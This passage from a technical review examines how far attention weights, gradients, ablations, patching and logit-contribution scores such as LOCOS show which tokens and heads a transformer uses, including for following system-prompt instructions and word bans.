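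They first checked whether the models needed attention by forcing all the attention weights to be equal. On the baseball and hockey posts, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The lowest correlations in the table above come from the baseball and hockey task, where attention hardly mattered. But the correlation was still only 0.47 for the diabetes notes, where attention mattered more, so this doesn't explain the whole result.

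They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For the negative cases in the diabetes notes, attention already varied a lot between these models, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights there.

In their most informative test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word on its own. One set of weights came from the BiLSTM and another from an adversary, a model trained to match the BiLSTM's predictions while attending as differently from it as possible.

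| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simpler network on all four tasks, so they contained information about which words matter. The adversary's weights did badly on three tasks but matched the BiLSTM's on anaemia. These results don't refute Jain and Wallace, because attention weights can show which words are useful for a task but still poorly reflect which words the model relied on for a particular text.

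Later studies narrowed the dispute further. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of adversary for question answering and sentence inference, but the adversary failed to produce different attention. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) trained recurrent models to keep their word vectors distinct, and shuffling the attention weights then changed the output significantly. This suggests that shuffling had little effect before because the vectors were nearly alike, so every weighted average of them was nearly the same. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) tied each vector more closely to its own word, and the adversary then had to change the predictions more to get different attention.

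Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the point of the debate because methods already exist for finding the words that mattered most for a prediction. These methods usually follow the whole path from input to output, while attention weights show only one step of it. Bastings and Filippova still consider the role of attention a proper subject of research. An analyst who only wants to know whether an instruction affected an answer can therefore skip attention, but finding out which head used the instruction requires both attention and a causal test.

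### What carries over to transformers

These results come from the only attention layer in a classifier, or from the last of two. Serrano and Smith say that multi-headed attention and self-attention might behave differently. There is reason to expect worse results in a chat model, because it has hundreds of heads and many layers in which information can mix.

Attention is the only way for tokens in a standard transformer to exchange information, whereas a BiLSTM has already mixed the words before attention begins. A transformer with useless attention weights would therefore lose access to its prompt. Bastings and Filippova cite a similar contrast from earlier work, in which random attention weights hardly affected text classification but equal weights seriously damaged translation.

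In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that attention weights can decide a transformer's answer. They studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, which are available as checkpoints from many stages of training. They found the checkpoint at which a model first completed a repeated list of numbers, and the one just before it. They then ran the earlier checkpoint with its own value vectors but with the later checkpoint's attention weights in some heads. Changing up to 16 heads closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints.

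The models were small, the tasks were simple, and the researchers picked the heads with the largest effects. The result shows that it matters where some heads attend, but not that large attention weights can be used to find those heads. In the removal tests on four larger decoders, described in the discussion of contribution weights, attention alone was the weaker guide to what the models needed.

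### What gradients measure

If f is the score of the answer and x_i the vector of token i, the length of the gradient ∇f with respect to x_i shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in that token. Bastings and Filippova distinguish this sensitivity from saliency, the effect that the token's actual vector has on the prediction. To estimate saliency, one can multiply the gradient by the input:

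∇_x_i f(x) · x_i

A model's output may be highly sensitive to changes at a position even though the token there contributes nothing. The gradient's norm would then be large, but the product of gradient and input would be close to zero.

Both versions can fail when the output is saturated, meaning that small changes no longer affect it. Suppose two heads carry the instruction to reply in French, with strengths a and b, and the score for French is min(1, a + b). If both strengths are 1, slightly weakening either head leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though removing both heads would reduce the score to 0.

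Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b_i, such as a vector of zeros, to the actual input:

(x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k=1..m ∇_x_i f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

In the example, the score rises along the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and stays flat along the second, so each head gets 0.5. However, the result depends on the baseline, and the points along the path are mixtures that never occur in normal use of the model.

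Jain and Wallace kept the attention weights fixed when they calculated gradients, so their gradients leave out any effect a word has by changing where the model attends. For an instruction such as "Answer only from the second document", that could be most of the effect. Leave-one-out includes this effect, and it gave similar results in their recurrent models.

Gradients of a token's probability can also mislead when compared across different steps of an answer. If p is the probability of one of two possible next tokens, its derivative with respect to the difference between their scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.50 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An instruction that has made French almost certain can therefore get a smaller gradient than one that has left both tokens about equally likely. Taking gradients of the score before the softmax avoids this particular problem.

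### What ablation, knockout and patching measure

Zero ablation measures everything a head adds, including any part that is the same for every prompt. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over other prompts, so it removes only the part that varies.

For example, suppose a head adds (5, 1) when the instruction is to answer in French and (5, −1) when it is to answer in German. Zeroing the output in the French case changes it by about 5.1. If half the reference prompts have each instruction, their average output is (5, 0). Replacing the French output with that average changes it by 1, which is the part that depends on the language. Later layers may rely so heavily on the constant 5 that zeroing the head damages every answer, which an analyst could mistake for evidence that the head carries the instruction.

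Mean ablation changes nothing if all the reference prompts ask for French, because the average is then (5, 1). The reference prompts have to vary in the respect under study.

Both methods can put the model in a state that it never reached in training. Bastings and Filippova warn that a fall in probability may then come from the unusual input rather than the loss of something important. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights because the averaged vector would otherwise have shrunk in a way that never happened in training.

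Attention knockout tests a route between tokens rather than a component. If blocking attention from the answer tokens to the instruction changes the answer, the direct route mattered. However, the block also increases the other attention weights, as deleting a token does, so a head's output can change even if the instruction's value vector was zero. If the answer doesn't change, the knockout shows only that the model can produce the same answer without that route.

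Activation patching replaces a state with one from a second prompt, so it tests the difference between the prompts. The model does produce the replacement state naturally, but other parts of the run still reflect the original prompt, so the combination may be unnatural.

All of these methods have trouble with components that work together. If a model has a backup head that takes over when the main head fails, removing the main head changes little, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the main head wasn't involved. If the model needs two heads at once, these methods overestimate how much each head contributes.

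| Test on a single head | Either head is enough | The model needs both heads |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from a normal run | No effect | Full effect |
| Restore it in an altered run | Full effect | No effect |

An analyst can tell these arrangements apart by testing both directions, and testing pairs or larger groups of heads also helps. Agreement between gradients and single removals is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the French example both give zero for each head.

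### Why deleting a sink does damage

Ablations of an attention sink are easy to misread because "removing the sink" can mean at least three things. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to a sink whose projected value vector has length 0.1. The weighted average of the other tokens' vectors has length 0.45 and is at right angles to the sink's vector. The head's output then has length 0.10.

| What the analyst does | Change in the head's output |
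|---|---|
| Sets the sink's value vector to zero | 0.09 |
| Removes the whole head | 0.10 |
| Blocks attention to the sink | 0.41 |

Blocking attention to the sink has by far the largest effect because it increases the other attention weights, as in the earlier three-token example, here by a factor of 10. When this happens in hundreds of heads at once, the model can fail badly even if the sink carried no content.

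The first token in a decoder can attend only to itself. If every prompt begins with the same start marker, the marker's key and value vectors in each layer are therefore the same for every prompt. These vectors can't contain information about the instruction, even if later layers rely on the value vector as a constant. A sink later in the prompt, such as the newline after a system message, can attend to the instruction and so may carry some of its content.

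Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, distinguish the sink token from the heads that attend to it. They cite earlier findings that models trained with a start marker can perform much worse without it. But when they removed the heads with the most attention on the marker from Gemma-3-4B, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight tests fell only from 0.648 to 0.641. The two findings are compatible because deleting the token affects every head that gives it any weight, including heads that also serve other functions.

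### Heads that attend mostly to the first token

Sok and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU. They scored each head by its average attention to the first token. Removing a high-scoring head left accuracy almost unchanged in all three models. The effects of removing low-scoring heads varied more, and some of these heads were clearly important.

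A high score is a fairly good sign that a head does little for MMLU, at least in the deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early layers also had high scores, but removing heads there occasionally lowered accuracy. Low scores are poor evidence that a head matters, because removing low-scoring heads from the early layers of the other two models did little harm.

The effect of removing one head also doesn't predict the effect of removing many. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 25%, MMLU accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.524 and perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Small losses may have added up, or the model may have run out of backup heads. A rival method, which chooses what to remove by the size of weights and activations, lowered MMLU accuracy further, to 0.344, but raised perplexity only to 10.75. Which heads a model can spare therefore depends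 on the output measured, and MMLU accuracy is weak evidence of whether a head helps the model obey a system prompt.

A result from Baherwani and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They replaced the attention weights of one head at a time with those from the later checkpoint. Many of the heads for which this most improved the answer were sinks, with every position attending to the first token, especially at early checkpoints. To focus on patterns they could interpret, they excluded these heads from their main analysis by discarding any head whose weight on the first token rises at every position between the two checkpoints.

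The difference in design can account for both results. Sok and colleagues removed heads from finished models, which measured what the heads contributed at that point. Baherwani and colleagues changed where a head attends in an unfinished model, which also removes whatever the head was adding before.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a sink with a short, opposing value vector, the head spreads its attention evenly over many tokens early in training and outputs a vector of length 0.45. Moving 88% of its attention to the sink changes the output by 0.44. Removing the head after that changes the output by only 0.08, because the remaining vector has length 0.08. This shift may help the model by stopping the head from adding irrelevant material, but it also leaves little output for ablation to remove.

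This is the most likely reading, but neither study tests it. One test would be to set the outputs of the same heads to zero in the earlier checkpoint. If the answer improves because these heads add almost nothing, zeroing them should help about as much as giving them sink-like attention. If it doesn't, the first token's value vector is probably supplying something useful. The models also differ greatly in size, and completing a list of numbers isn't much like answering exam questions.

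An analyst should not discard every head with a high first-token score before running causal tests, especially if the score comes from a different kind of prompt.

### Multiplying a patching effect by attention

A causal test on a head doesn't show which tokens the head got its information from. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, combine patching with value-weighted attention to fill this gap. For each token t, they average over N prompts

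λ_n · α_n,t · ‖v_n,t‖

Here λ_n is the effect of patching the head on the probability of the answer in prompt n, α_n,t is the head's attention weight on the token, and ‖v_n,t‖ is the length of the token's value vector before the output matrix is applied. A token scores highly if its attention-weighted value vector is large in a head whose patching strongly affects the answer's probability. A head with λ close to zero adds little to any token's score, however it distributes its attention.

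The researchers tried this on sequences of 29 numbers in which the steps between successive numbers begin to repeat partway through. To predict the next number, Llama 3.1-8B has to find the right earlier step and add it to the last number. They copied each head's output at the final position of such a sequence into a run on a list of only 100s. λ is how much this raises the probability that the model assigns to the sum of 100 and the right step.

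The five highest-scoring tokens were the last number, the point where the steps begin to repeat, the number that holds the required step, and two numbers that help to locate it. A separate experiment, which patched residual stream vectors one position at a time, also identified the number that holds the step. This is good evidence for that token, but the main evidence for the other four is that they make sense. The researchers used only sequences that the model had completed correctly, and they did not compare the score with plain attention weights.

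The score could be useful for instructions if λ is taken from prompts that differ only in the instruction. However, λ is a single value for the whole head, so the scores of different tokens differ only because of their attention weights and vector lengths. In the head described earlier, the sink, the instruction and the question add vectors of length 0.07, 0.10 and 0.40. If patching that head has an effect of 0.30, the scores are 0.021, 0.030 and 0.120, ignoring the output matrix. The question would score four times as high as the instruction even if the effect came entirely from the instruction's vector. Patching one token's contribution at a time would show which tokens produce the effect, but it would take many more runs.

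### Instruction content that has moved

The fifth premise is about position. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model gathers an instruction in one place before it processes the question. It used OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters. Each prompt began with an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", and ended with a word to apply it to.

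They took the residual stream vector at the last token of the instruction, which was always a full stop or a colon. They then gave the model only a filler token followed by the word, and replaced the filler's vector with the one from the instruction. The correct answer moved up the model's ranking of next tokens. The vector at the punctuation mark therefore contained enough information about the instruction to help the model follow it without the instruction's words.

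Copying the vectors from two layers at once usually helped more than the sum of the gains from copying each layer's alone. Some of this may come from the main measure, which is one divided by the answer's rank. Moving from rank 100 to rank 10 adds only 0.09, while moving from 10 to 1 adds 0.90. But the raw scores had the same pattern, so the measure probably isn't the whole explanation. As Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out, testing a single component can undervalue it when its effect depends on another component that isn't active.

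They also traced paths through the one-billion-parameter models and usually found that more paths toward the right answer started at the instruction's last token than at any other. One exception was a two-sentence instruction that asked whether an animal can fly and then told the model to print "yes" or "no". Most of its paths started at the first full stop, where the task had already been fully stated. This is suggestive, but the tracing follows only the tokens that receive the most attention, so it can't serve as independent evidence that attention finds the right tokens.

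The patching result shows that the punctuation mark's vector alone can be enough to help. The model may not normally depend on it, because later tokens in a normal run can also attend to the instruction's words. But the result makes it risky to exclude punctuation when summing attention to an instruction, because the final full stop may act as a sink, carry information about the whole instruction, or do both in different heads.

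*Instruction Anchor* gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B an image and a text that supported different answers, followed by an instruction about which to believe. Blocking the answer's attention to the image or the text had little effect, but blocking the instruction's attention to them did much more harm. The instruction's tokens had apparently collected the competing answers. In over 95% of the cases where the model obeyed, the researchers could read its choice from those tokens in the deeper layers.

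Blocking attention to the image and the text from the words about format, such as a request to answer with a single word, made little difference. These words were just as close to the answer, so closeness alone doesn't explain why the information went to the words that specified the choice.

These models still needed direct attention from the answer to the instruction's tokens, since blocking it in the deeper layers severely reduced how well the models followed the instruction. The study therefore gives no evidence that late attention to the instruction understates its use, but it does show that high attention can be misleading. A head that attends to the word "image" in the instruction may be retrieving the answer found in the image, and its attention plot would look the same as if it were using the instruction itself.

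The OLMo-2 result is closer to the case where late attention understates how much the model uses the instruction. Suppose that, while the model generates the answer, a head gives 0.02 of its attention to the instruction's words, 0.12 to the full stop after them and 0.30 to the user's question. Its instruction attention mass is 0.02, or 0.14 if the full stop counts. If the question's tokens also carry information from the instruction, both figures leave out what the head reads through them.

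Attention knockouts can show how information from the instruction reaches the answer. An analyst can block attention to the instruction from the answer's tokens, from the rest of the prompt, or from both. If only the block on the rest of the prompt changes the answer, the model uses the instruction indirectly, through the other prompt tokens, so low attention to the instruction during the answer doesn't mean the model ignored it. If neither block has an effect alone but the two together do, either route can make up for the loss of the other. Both blocks must cover all layers, because the information could otherwise pass through the unblocked ones.

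## Scoring heads by what they write toward the answer

Contribution weights compare what a head takes from each token with the head's output. Another approach compares the same quantity with the direction that represents a word of the answer. Researchers have used this approach mainly to find retrieval heads, which bring information from a relevant part of the prompt into the answer.

### Finding heads that copy

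Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified these heads from attention weights. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asked a question that the needle answers. At each step of the answer, a head gets credit if the token it attends to most lies in the needle and is also the token the model is writing. With k for the needle's tokens and g for the tokens that earned the head credit, its retrieval score is

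|g ∩ k| / |k|

A head credited with 9 of a needle's 10 tokens scores 0.9. The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and counted it as a retrieval head if the average exceeded 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold. When they masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's needle score fell below 50, while masking random heads lowered it much less. Chat models had nearly the same retrieval heads as the base models they came from, with correlations above 0.8, so these heads seem to form before a model learns to follow instructions.

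When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads had mostly attended to the first token. This fits the view that a sink lets a head stay idle.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the same score, which counts only copying. A head that reads "Paris" and helps the model write "France" gets no credit, because the two words differ. The score is also based only on the most-attended token, so a head that puts 0.60 of its attention on a sink and 0.30 on the right word gets no credit even if it copies that word.

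In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) used NoLiMa, a test in which the model has to understand the needle instead of repeating its wording. The top head's average retrieval score was 0.97 on the copying test but 0.03 on NoLiMa.

### The logit contribution

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before the softmax. Leaving aside a final normalisation, it is the dot product of the last residual stream vector and a learned vector u_y for token y. The residual stream is a sum, so each vector that a head adds has its own part in that dot product:

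φ_ij = u_y · (α_ij v_j W_O)

This logit contribution is how much the head raises or lowers the score of word y through token j. It depends on the attention weight, the length of the projected value vector and how closely that vector points toward word y. Unlike contribution weights, logit contributions don't have to sum to 1 within a head, so an idle head gets values close to zero.

Gema and colleagues illustrate the difference with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki". The first gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds a vector at right angles to the direction for "Yuki", so its φ is about 0. The second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but has a φ of 1.3. Raising a word's logit by 1.3 multiplies its odds against any other word by about 3.7. Ranking by attention would select the first head, while ranking by φ would select the second. The researchers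 use the same 0.08 and 1.3 in a longer example whose numbers they call illustrative, so this pair explains the measure but isn't evidence that such heads are common.

Their LOCOS score (short for Logit-Contribution Scoring) compares the needle with the rest of the text. With S for the needle's positions and N for the number of positions in total, they calculate

Φ⁺ = Σ_j∈S φ_ij,  Φ⁻ = (|S| / (N − |S|)) Σ_j∉S φ_ij

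and average Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ over the steps at which the model writes a correct answer token. The factor in Φ⁻ scales the rest of the text down to the needle's length. In the longer example, a 12-token needle adds 4.7 to the answer's logit and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, which the factor reduces to 0.23. The difference is 4.47. In total, the rest of the text adds about 12 times as much as the needle, so a high score means that the needle's tokens add a lot for their number. It doesn't mean that most of the head's support for the answer comes from them.

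### Tests on six models

Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on three Qwen3 models, two Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B. To ablate a head, they replaced its query with an average query, so its attention no longer depended on the text. They measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on 800 NoLiMa questions that they hadn't used to choose the heads.

Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads intact. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced this to 0.000. Ablating the top 50 heads by Wu and colleagues' score, the strongest baseline in the main comparison, reduced it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. With 50 LOCOS heads ablated, the score was close to zero in five models and about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B. The models could still do arithmetic and recall facts about as well as before, so the ablation hadn't damaged their abilities in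 general.

LOCOS differs from the older score both in measuring what heads write and in comparing the needle with the rest of the text, so the comparison with 0.292 doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. To separate the two, the researchers still compared the needle with the rest of the text but replaced φ with the plain attention weight.

| ROUGE-L after ablation | Qwen3-8B, 50 heads | Qwen3-32B, 50 heads | Gemma-3-27B, 20 heads |
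|---|---|---|---|
| Heads chosen by LOCOS | 0.000 | 0.077 | 0.369 |
| Heads chosen by attention, same comparison | 0.148 | 0.346 | 0.118 |

On Qwen3-8B, this attention-only control covers about half the distance from 0.292 to zero. LOCOS did better than the control on three of the six models and about as well on two, but on Gemma-3-27B the heads chosen by attention were more important. Gema and colleagues conclude that φ mainly makes the choice of heads more reliable, which is a fair reading of the results on six models.

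The heads chosen on NoLiMa also mattered for two other long-text benchmarks. In Qwen3-8B, ablating them reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. Across all models and both benchmarks, ablating LOCOS heads reduced accuracy the most in 6 of 12 cases. On MuSiQue, ablating the heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' score reduced accuracy more in both Gemma models and OLMo, perhaps because that benchmark also requires copying.

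### Is the test circular?

LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so ablating them might lower that logit even if the heads played no part in retrieval. Gema and colleagues checked this by ablating the lowest-scoring heads, which they say also raise the answer's logit strongly, but from tokens outside the needle. Ablating these heads did no more harm than ablating random ones.

This control is weaker than it looks, because a head can also get a negative score when what it takes from the needle lowers the answer's logit, as the researchers note in their derivation. The scaling factor probably makes this more common. In the 3,000-token example, a head that added nothing from the needle would have to add 249 to the answer's logit from elsewhere to score −1. If many of the lowest-scoring heads lower the answer's logit, ablating them should be harmless even if the objection is correct.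 The damage on MuSiQue and BABILong is a better reply to the objection, because the researchers didn't use those benchmarks to choose the heads.

The random heads aren't an ideal control either, because Gema and colleagues drew them from the whole model, while the LOCOS heads of several models are mostly in late layers. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, with the same number of random heads from each layer.

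The type of ablation matters too. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) objects that disturbing a head's query changes where the head attends but still lets it write to the residual stream, which zeroing its output would prevent. LOCOS therefore ranks heads by what they write, but the query ablation tests whether they need to attend to the right place.

### The direct path to the output

The formula for φ counts only a head's direct contribution to the final dot product. Later heads and feed-forward networks also take the head's output as input and may amplify, cancel or transform it. For example, a head in an early layer might add a vector that means "reply in French", which a later feed-forward network turns into a higher logit for "Je". The head's φ for "Je" could be zero even though the reply depends on that head.

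The formula may therefore favour late layers, which have less computation after them. In all three Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads were in the last quarter of the layers. Gema and colleagues repeated the calculation for Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that approximates what the later layers do to a vector. Most of the high scores were still in late layers, but two heads in layer 11 that the direct formula had missed now scored highly. The correction closed much of the gap to the attention-only control when they ablated many heads, but it selected the first few heads less well. The formula's reliance on the direct path therefore doesn't fully explain why the attention-only control did better on that model.

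They also compared LOCOS with activation patching, which takes later layers into account. They copied one head's output at a time from a run with the needle into a run without it, and measured how much this favoured the right answer over its strongest competitor. Both methods mostly chose heads in the upper layers, but their top-ten lists shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B.

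That is still more than chance, since two random sets of ten from Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would share about 0.09 heads on average. Patching one head at a time can also underestimate the importance of heads that depend on each other. Gema and colleagues therefore say that the top LOCOS heads matter as a group, and that the list doesn't identify heads that are important individually.

### Attention and causal effect in other 2026 studies

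Attention can work well for choosing heads when the analyst already knows which passage is relevant. Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, studied models that carry out household and shopping tasks with a record of an earlier task in the prompt. They ranked heads by their total attention to the relevant part of the record. Masking the top 5 or 10 heads removed most of the record's benefit, while masking random heads had little effect. They then ranked the parts of the record by the attention they received from the selected heads. Deleting the top fifth hurt performance much more than deleting the bottom fifth.

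They also describe failures they call "attended but wrong". In one, the model should have heated a mug in a microwave, and the selected heads attended to the step that explained how. But that step also contained misleading words about opening the microwave, and the model opened it instead. The attention correctly showed which step the model was reading, but not what the model would take from that step.

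*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026), which traces answers to their sources in documents with text and images, compares two rankings of heads. The first uses average attention to the evidence. The second, which the paper labels causal, uses how much a head's attention falls when unrelated material replaces the evidence. This tests whether attention depends on the content, which is the first premise, but not whether the head affects the answer. Heads shared between the top 20 for text and the top 20 for images made up 38% of the combined set under the second ranking, compared with 21% under the first.

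*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) selected heads without using attention weights. The researchers gave five models a record with a website's domain name and IP address, asked for one of the two, and ranked heads by how much ablating each one lowered the log-probability of the answer's first token. They then patched the top 50 and kept 20 that mattered more for this task than for control questions. A second search removed heads in growing groups. The two searches shared only three to five heads, but removing either set did equal damage. Because the second search chose at most ten heads, the shared ones made up at least 30% of its choices. Even so, two methods that both measure effects on the answer can disagree about which heads matter most, so LOCOS's small overlap with patching isn't by itself a sign that φ fails.

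Rankings by attention and by output also overlap only partly. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, 35 to 47 heads per model ranked highly on both where they attended and what they wrote. Another 53 to 65 ranked highly only on where they attended, and 53 to 65 only on what they wrote. Combining measures doesn't always help. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) ablated six heads at a time in a classification task. For correct positive answers, ablating the heads ranked highest by a score that combined logit projection with contribution size did the most damage, lowering F1 by 0.014 compared with 0.009 for projection alone. For correct negative answers, projection alone identified the more damaging set, lowering F1 by 0.015 compared with 0.009 for the combined score.

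### Choosing a target for an instruction

For a retrieval question, the vector u_y comes from the words of the right answer. An instruction like "Answer in French" doesn't contain the words of the reply, so the analyst has to choose a target.

One possible target is the token the model ranks highest at the start of its reply. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) uses this target to compare two instructions, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison to change the model's behaviour. Suppose the system message requires English, the user asks for French and the model is about to begin with "Je". For each head, the method adds up each instruction's contributions to the logit of "Je". If the user instruction's total exceeds the system instruction's by more than a set margin, the method lengthens the system instruction's value vectors and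 shortens the user instruction's.

In one set of conflicts, this edit increased the share of replies in which Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system message from 6.8% to 83.5%. The result shows that an instruction's value vectors can affect obedience. It is weaker evidence that φ finds the heads that use the instruction in the unedited model, because the target here is the disobedient word. Suppose that, through one head, the system message adds −0.5 to the logit of the disobedient word, "Je", and the user's message adds 0.1. The system message has the stronger influence and correctly makes "Je" less likely, but the rule treats the head as a problem because 0.1 is greater than −0.5. The edit still helps, because doubling the system message's value vectors changes −0.5 to −1.0.

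The difference between an obedient word and a disobedient one is probably a better target:

φ("Je") − φ("I") = (u_Je − u_I) · (α_ij v_j W_O)

Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the model's choice, so only differences between logits matter. If an instruction adds 1.0 to "Je" and 1.2 to "I", its φ for "Je" is positive, but the instruction favours English. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) measures the difference between support for the correct and incorrect labels in tasks that the model learns from examples in its prompt. It finds heads that support the answer and heads that work against it.

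Applying this to "Answer in French" is an inference from that work. A reply can begin in many ways, so the analyst would need to average over many French and English openings. For a minimum-length instruction, the target might be the end-of-reply marker, which the instruction should make less likely until the reply is long enough. For "Be polite", any target would miss a lot because no short list of words would cover most ways of obeying it.

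The analyst also has to choose which generation steps to score. A ban on "Paris" can matter only where the model might otherwise write "Paris", so averaging over the whole reply would hide its effect. LOCOS averages only over steps at which the model writes a correct answer token. If applied unchanged to instructions, it would leave out the failures to follow them, which an analyst might most want to explain.

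### A ban lowers a logit

When an instruction bans a word, the obvious target is that word's logit, which a working instruction should lower. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found heads that lower the logits of forbidden digits in a model trained on Sudoku. When a digit is already in a column, a head that covers that column lowers the digit's logit in the column's other cells. Replacing such heads' outputs with averages confirmed that they were responsible. The model learned the Sudoku rules in training, not from its prompt, so this shows only that heads can enforce a constraint in this way.

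We can apply the same calculation to an instruction, using the three-token head from earlier. Suppose the instruction is "do not say Paris" and the direction for "Paris" is (1, 0). The instruction's vector, (−0.10, 0), contributes −0.10 to the logit of "Paris", the question's contributes +0.40, and the sink's contributes nothing. The head therefore raises the logit by 0.30 instead of 0.40, so the instruction has its intended effect through this head but is too weak to stop the head from favouring "Paris".

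The contribution weight of −0.32 couldn't show this, because it doesn't measure which words the head's output favours. If (1, 0) had been the direction for a word the instruction required, the same −0.10 would mean the instruction was backfiring. For a word in the direction (0, 1), the instruction's contribution would be zero.

The LOCOS score would place this head near the bottom of the ranking. With the instruction as the relevant passage, Φ⁺ is −0.10 and Φ⁻ is half of 0.40, or 0.20, so the score is −0.30. Reversing the sign for bans would move the head to the top, but two thirds of its score would then come from the question's push toward "Paris". A head that didn't use the ban could score 0.20 from that push alone. It would therefore be safer to report Φ⁺ separately for instructions.

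Wu and colleagues' score could even credit a head when the model disobeys, because the ban contains the forbidden word. If the model writes "Paris" while a head attends most to "Paris" in the ban, the head is counted as having retrieved the word.

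## Attention to instructions compared with obedience

Most of the experiments so far tested how well models predict text, retrieve facts or classify reviews. Only a few studies have compared attention to an instruction with whether the model obeyed it. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measure attention and define failure in different ways.

### Less attention after step-by-step reasoning

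The main evidence that attention and obedience go together comes from *When Thinking Fails*, by Li, Yu and colleagues. They found that models often follow instructions less well when they write out their reasoning before answering. They tested this on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, and on ComplexBench, which has 1,150 prompts with constraints that depend on one another. With reasoning, accuracy fell for 13 of the 14 models on IFEval and for all 14 on ComplexBench. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

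To explain these falls, they measured constraint attention. Write a_j(l,t) for the attention weight on prompt token j in layer l at step t, averaged over the layer's heads. C is the set of constraint tokens and A is the set of steps in the final answer, leaving out the reasoning. The constraint attention of a layer is

β(l) = (1 / (|A| |C|)) Σ_t∈A Σ_j∈C a_j(l,t)

and the drop is the value without reasoning minus the value with it.

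Constraint attention dropped for most prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on IFEval, the average drop was larger where reasoning had made the answer worse than where it had made the answer better, especially in the early and middle layers. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that lower constraint attention predicts these failures. But they compare averages, which don't show how often an analyst could correctly predict a failure from the drop.

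Some of the drop is arithmetic, because the written-out reasoning lengthens the context and leaves less attention for each token. Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain why the drop was larger in failures, because the researchers found no meaningful correlation between its length and how well models followed instructions. The length of the answer might explain it, since one common failure was to exceed a word limit, and a longer answer has more steps at which the constraint competes with a long context for attention. In such cases, the failure would cause the low attention rather than result from it.

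The formula doesn't correct for value vectors or attention sinks, so a larger sink share in the run with reasoning would also lower constraint attention. The study doesn't replace the constraints with other text, remove any head's output or check whether the constraints' content has moved to other tokens, so it tests none of the five premises.

Its remedies don't fill the gap, because none of them changes attention directly. One remedy, a classifier trained to decide when a model should reason, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on IFEval to 69.7%, compared with 59.0% when the model always reasoned. The improvement confirms that reasoning caused some of the failures, but not that it did so by lowering attention to the constraints.

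### A forbidden word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each called for an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, but banned that word. Rana also measured how likely the word was without the ban and called this probability semantic pressure. The model broke the ban in 5% of sampled answers when semantic pressure was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more.

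The first version of the study, from January 2026, reported a warning pattern in 87.5% of failures, in which the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not". Rana took this as a sign that naming the word had primed the model to say it. That version cautioned that attention weights don't directly show what information a model uses, but still sorted most failures by them. It didn't report how often the pattern appeared in successes.

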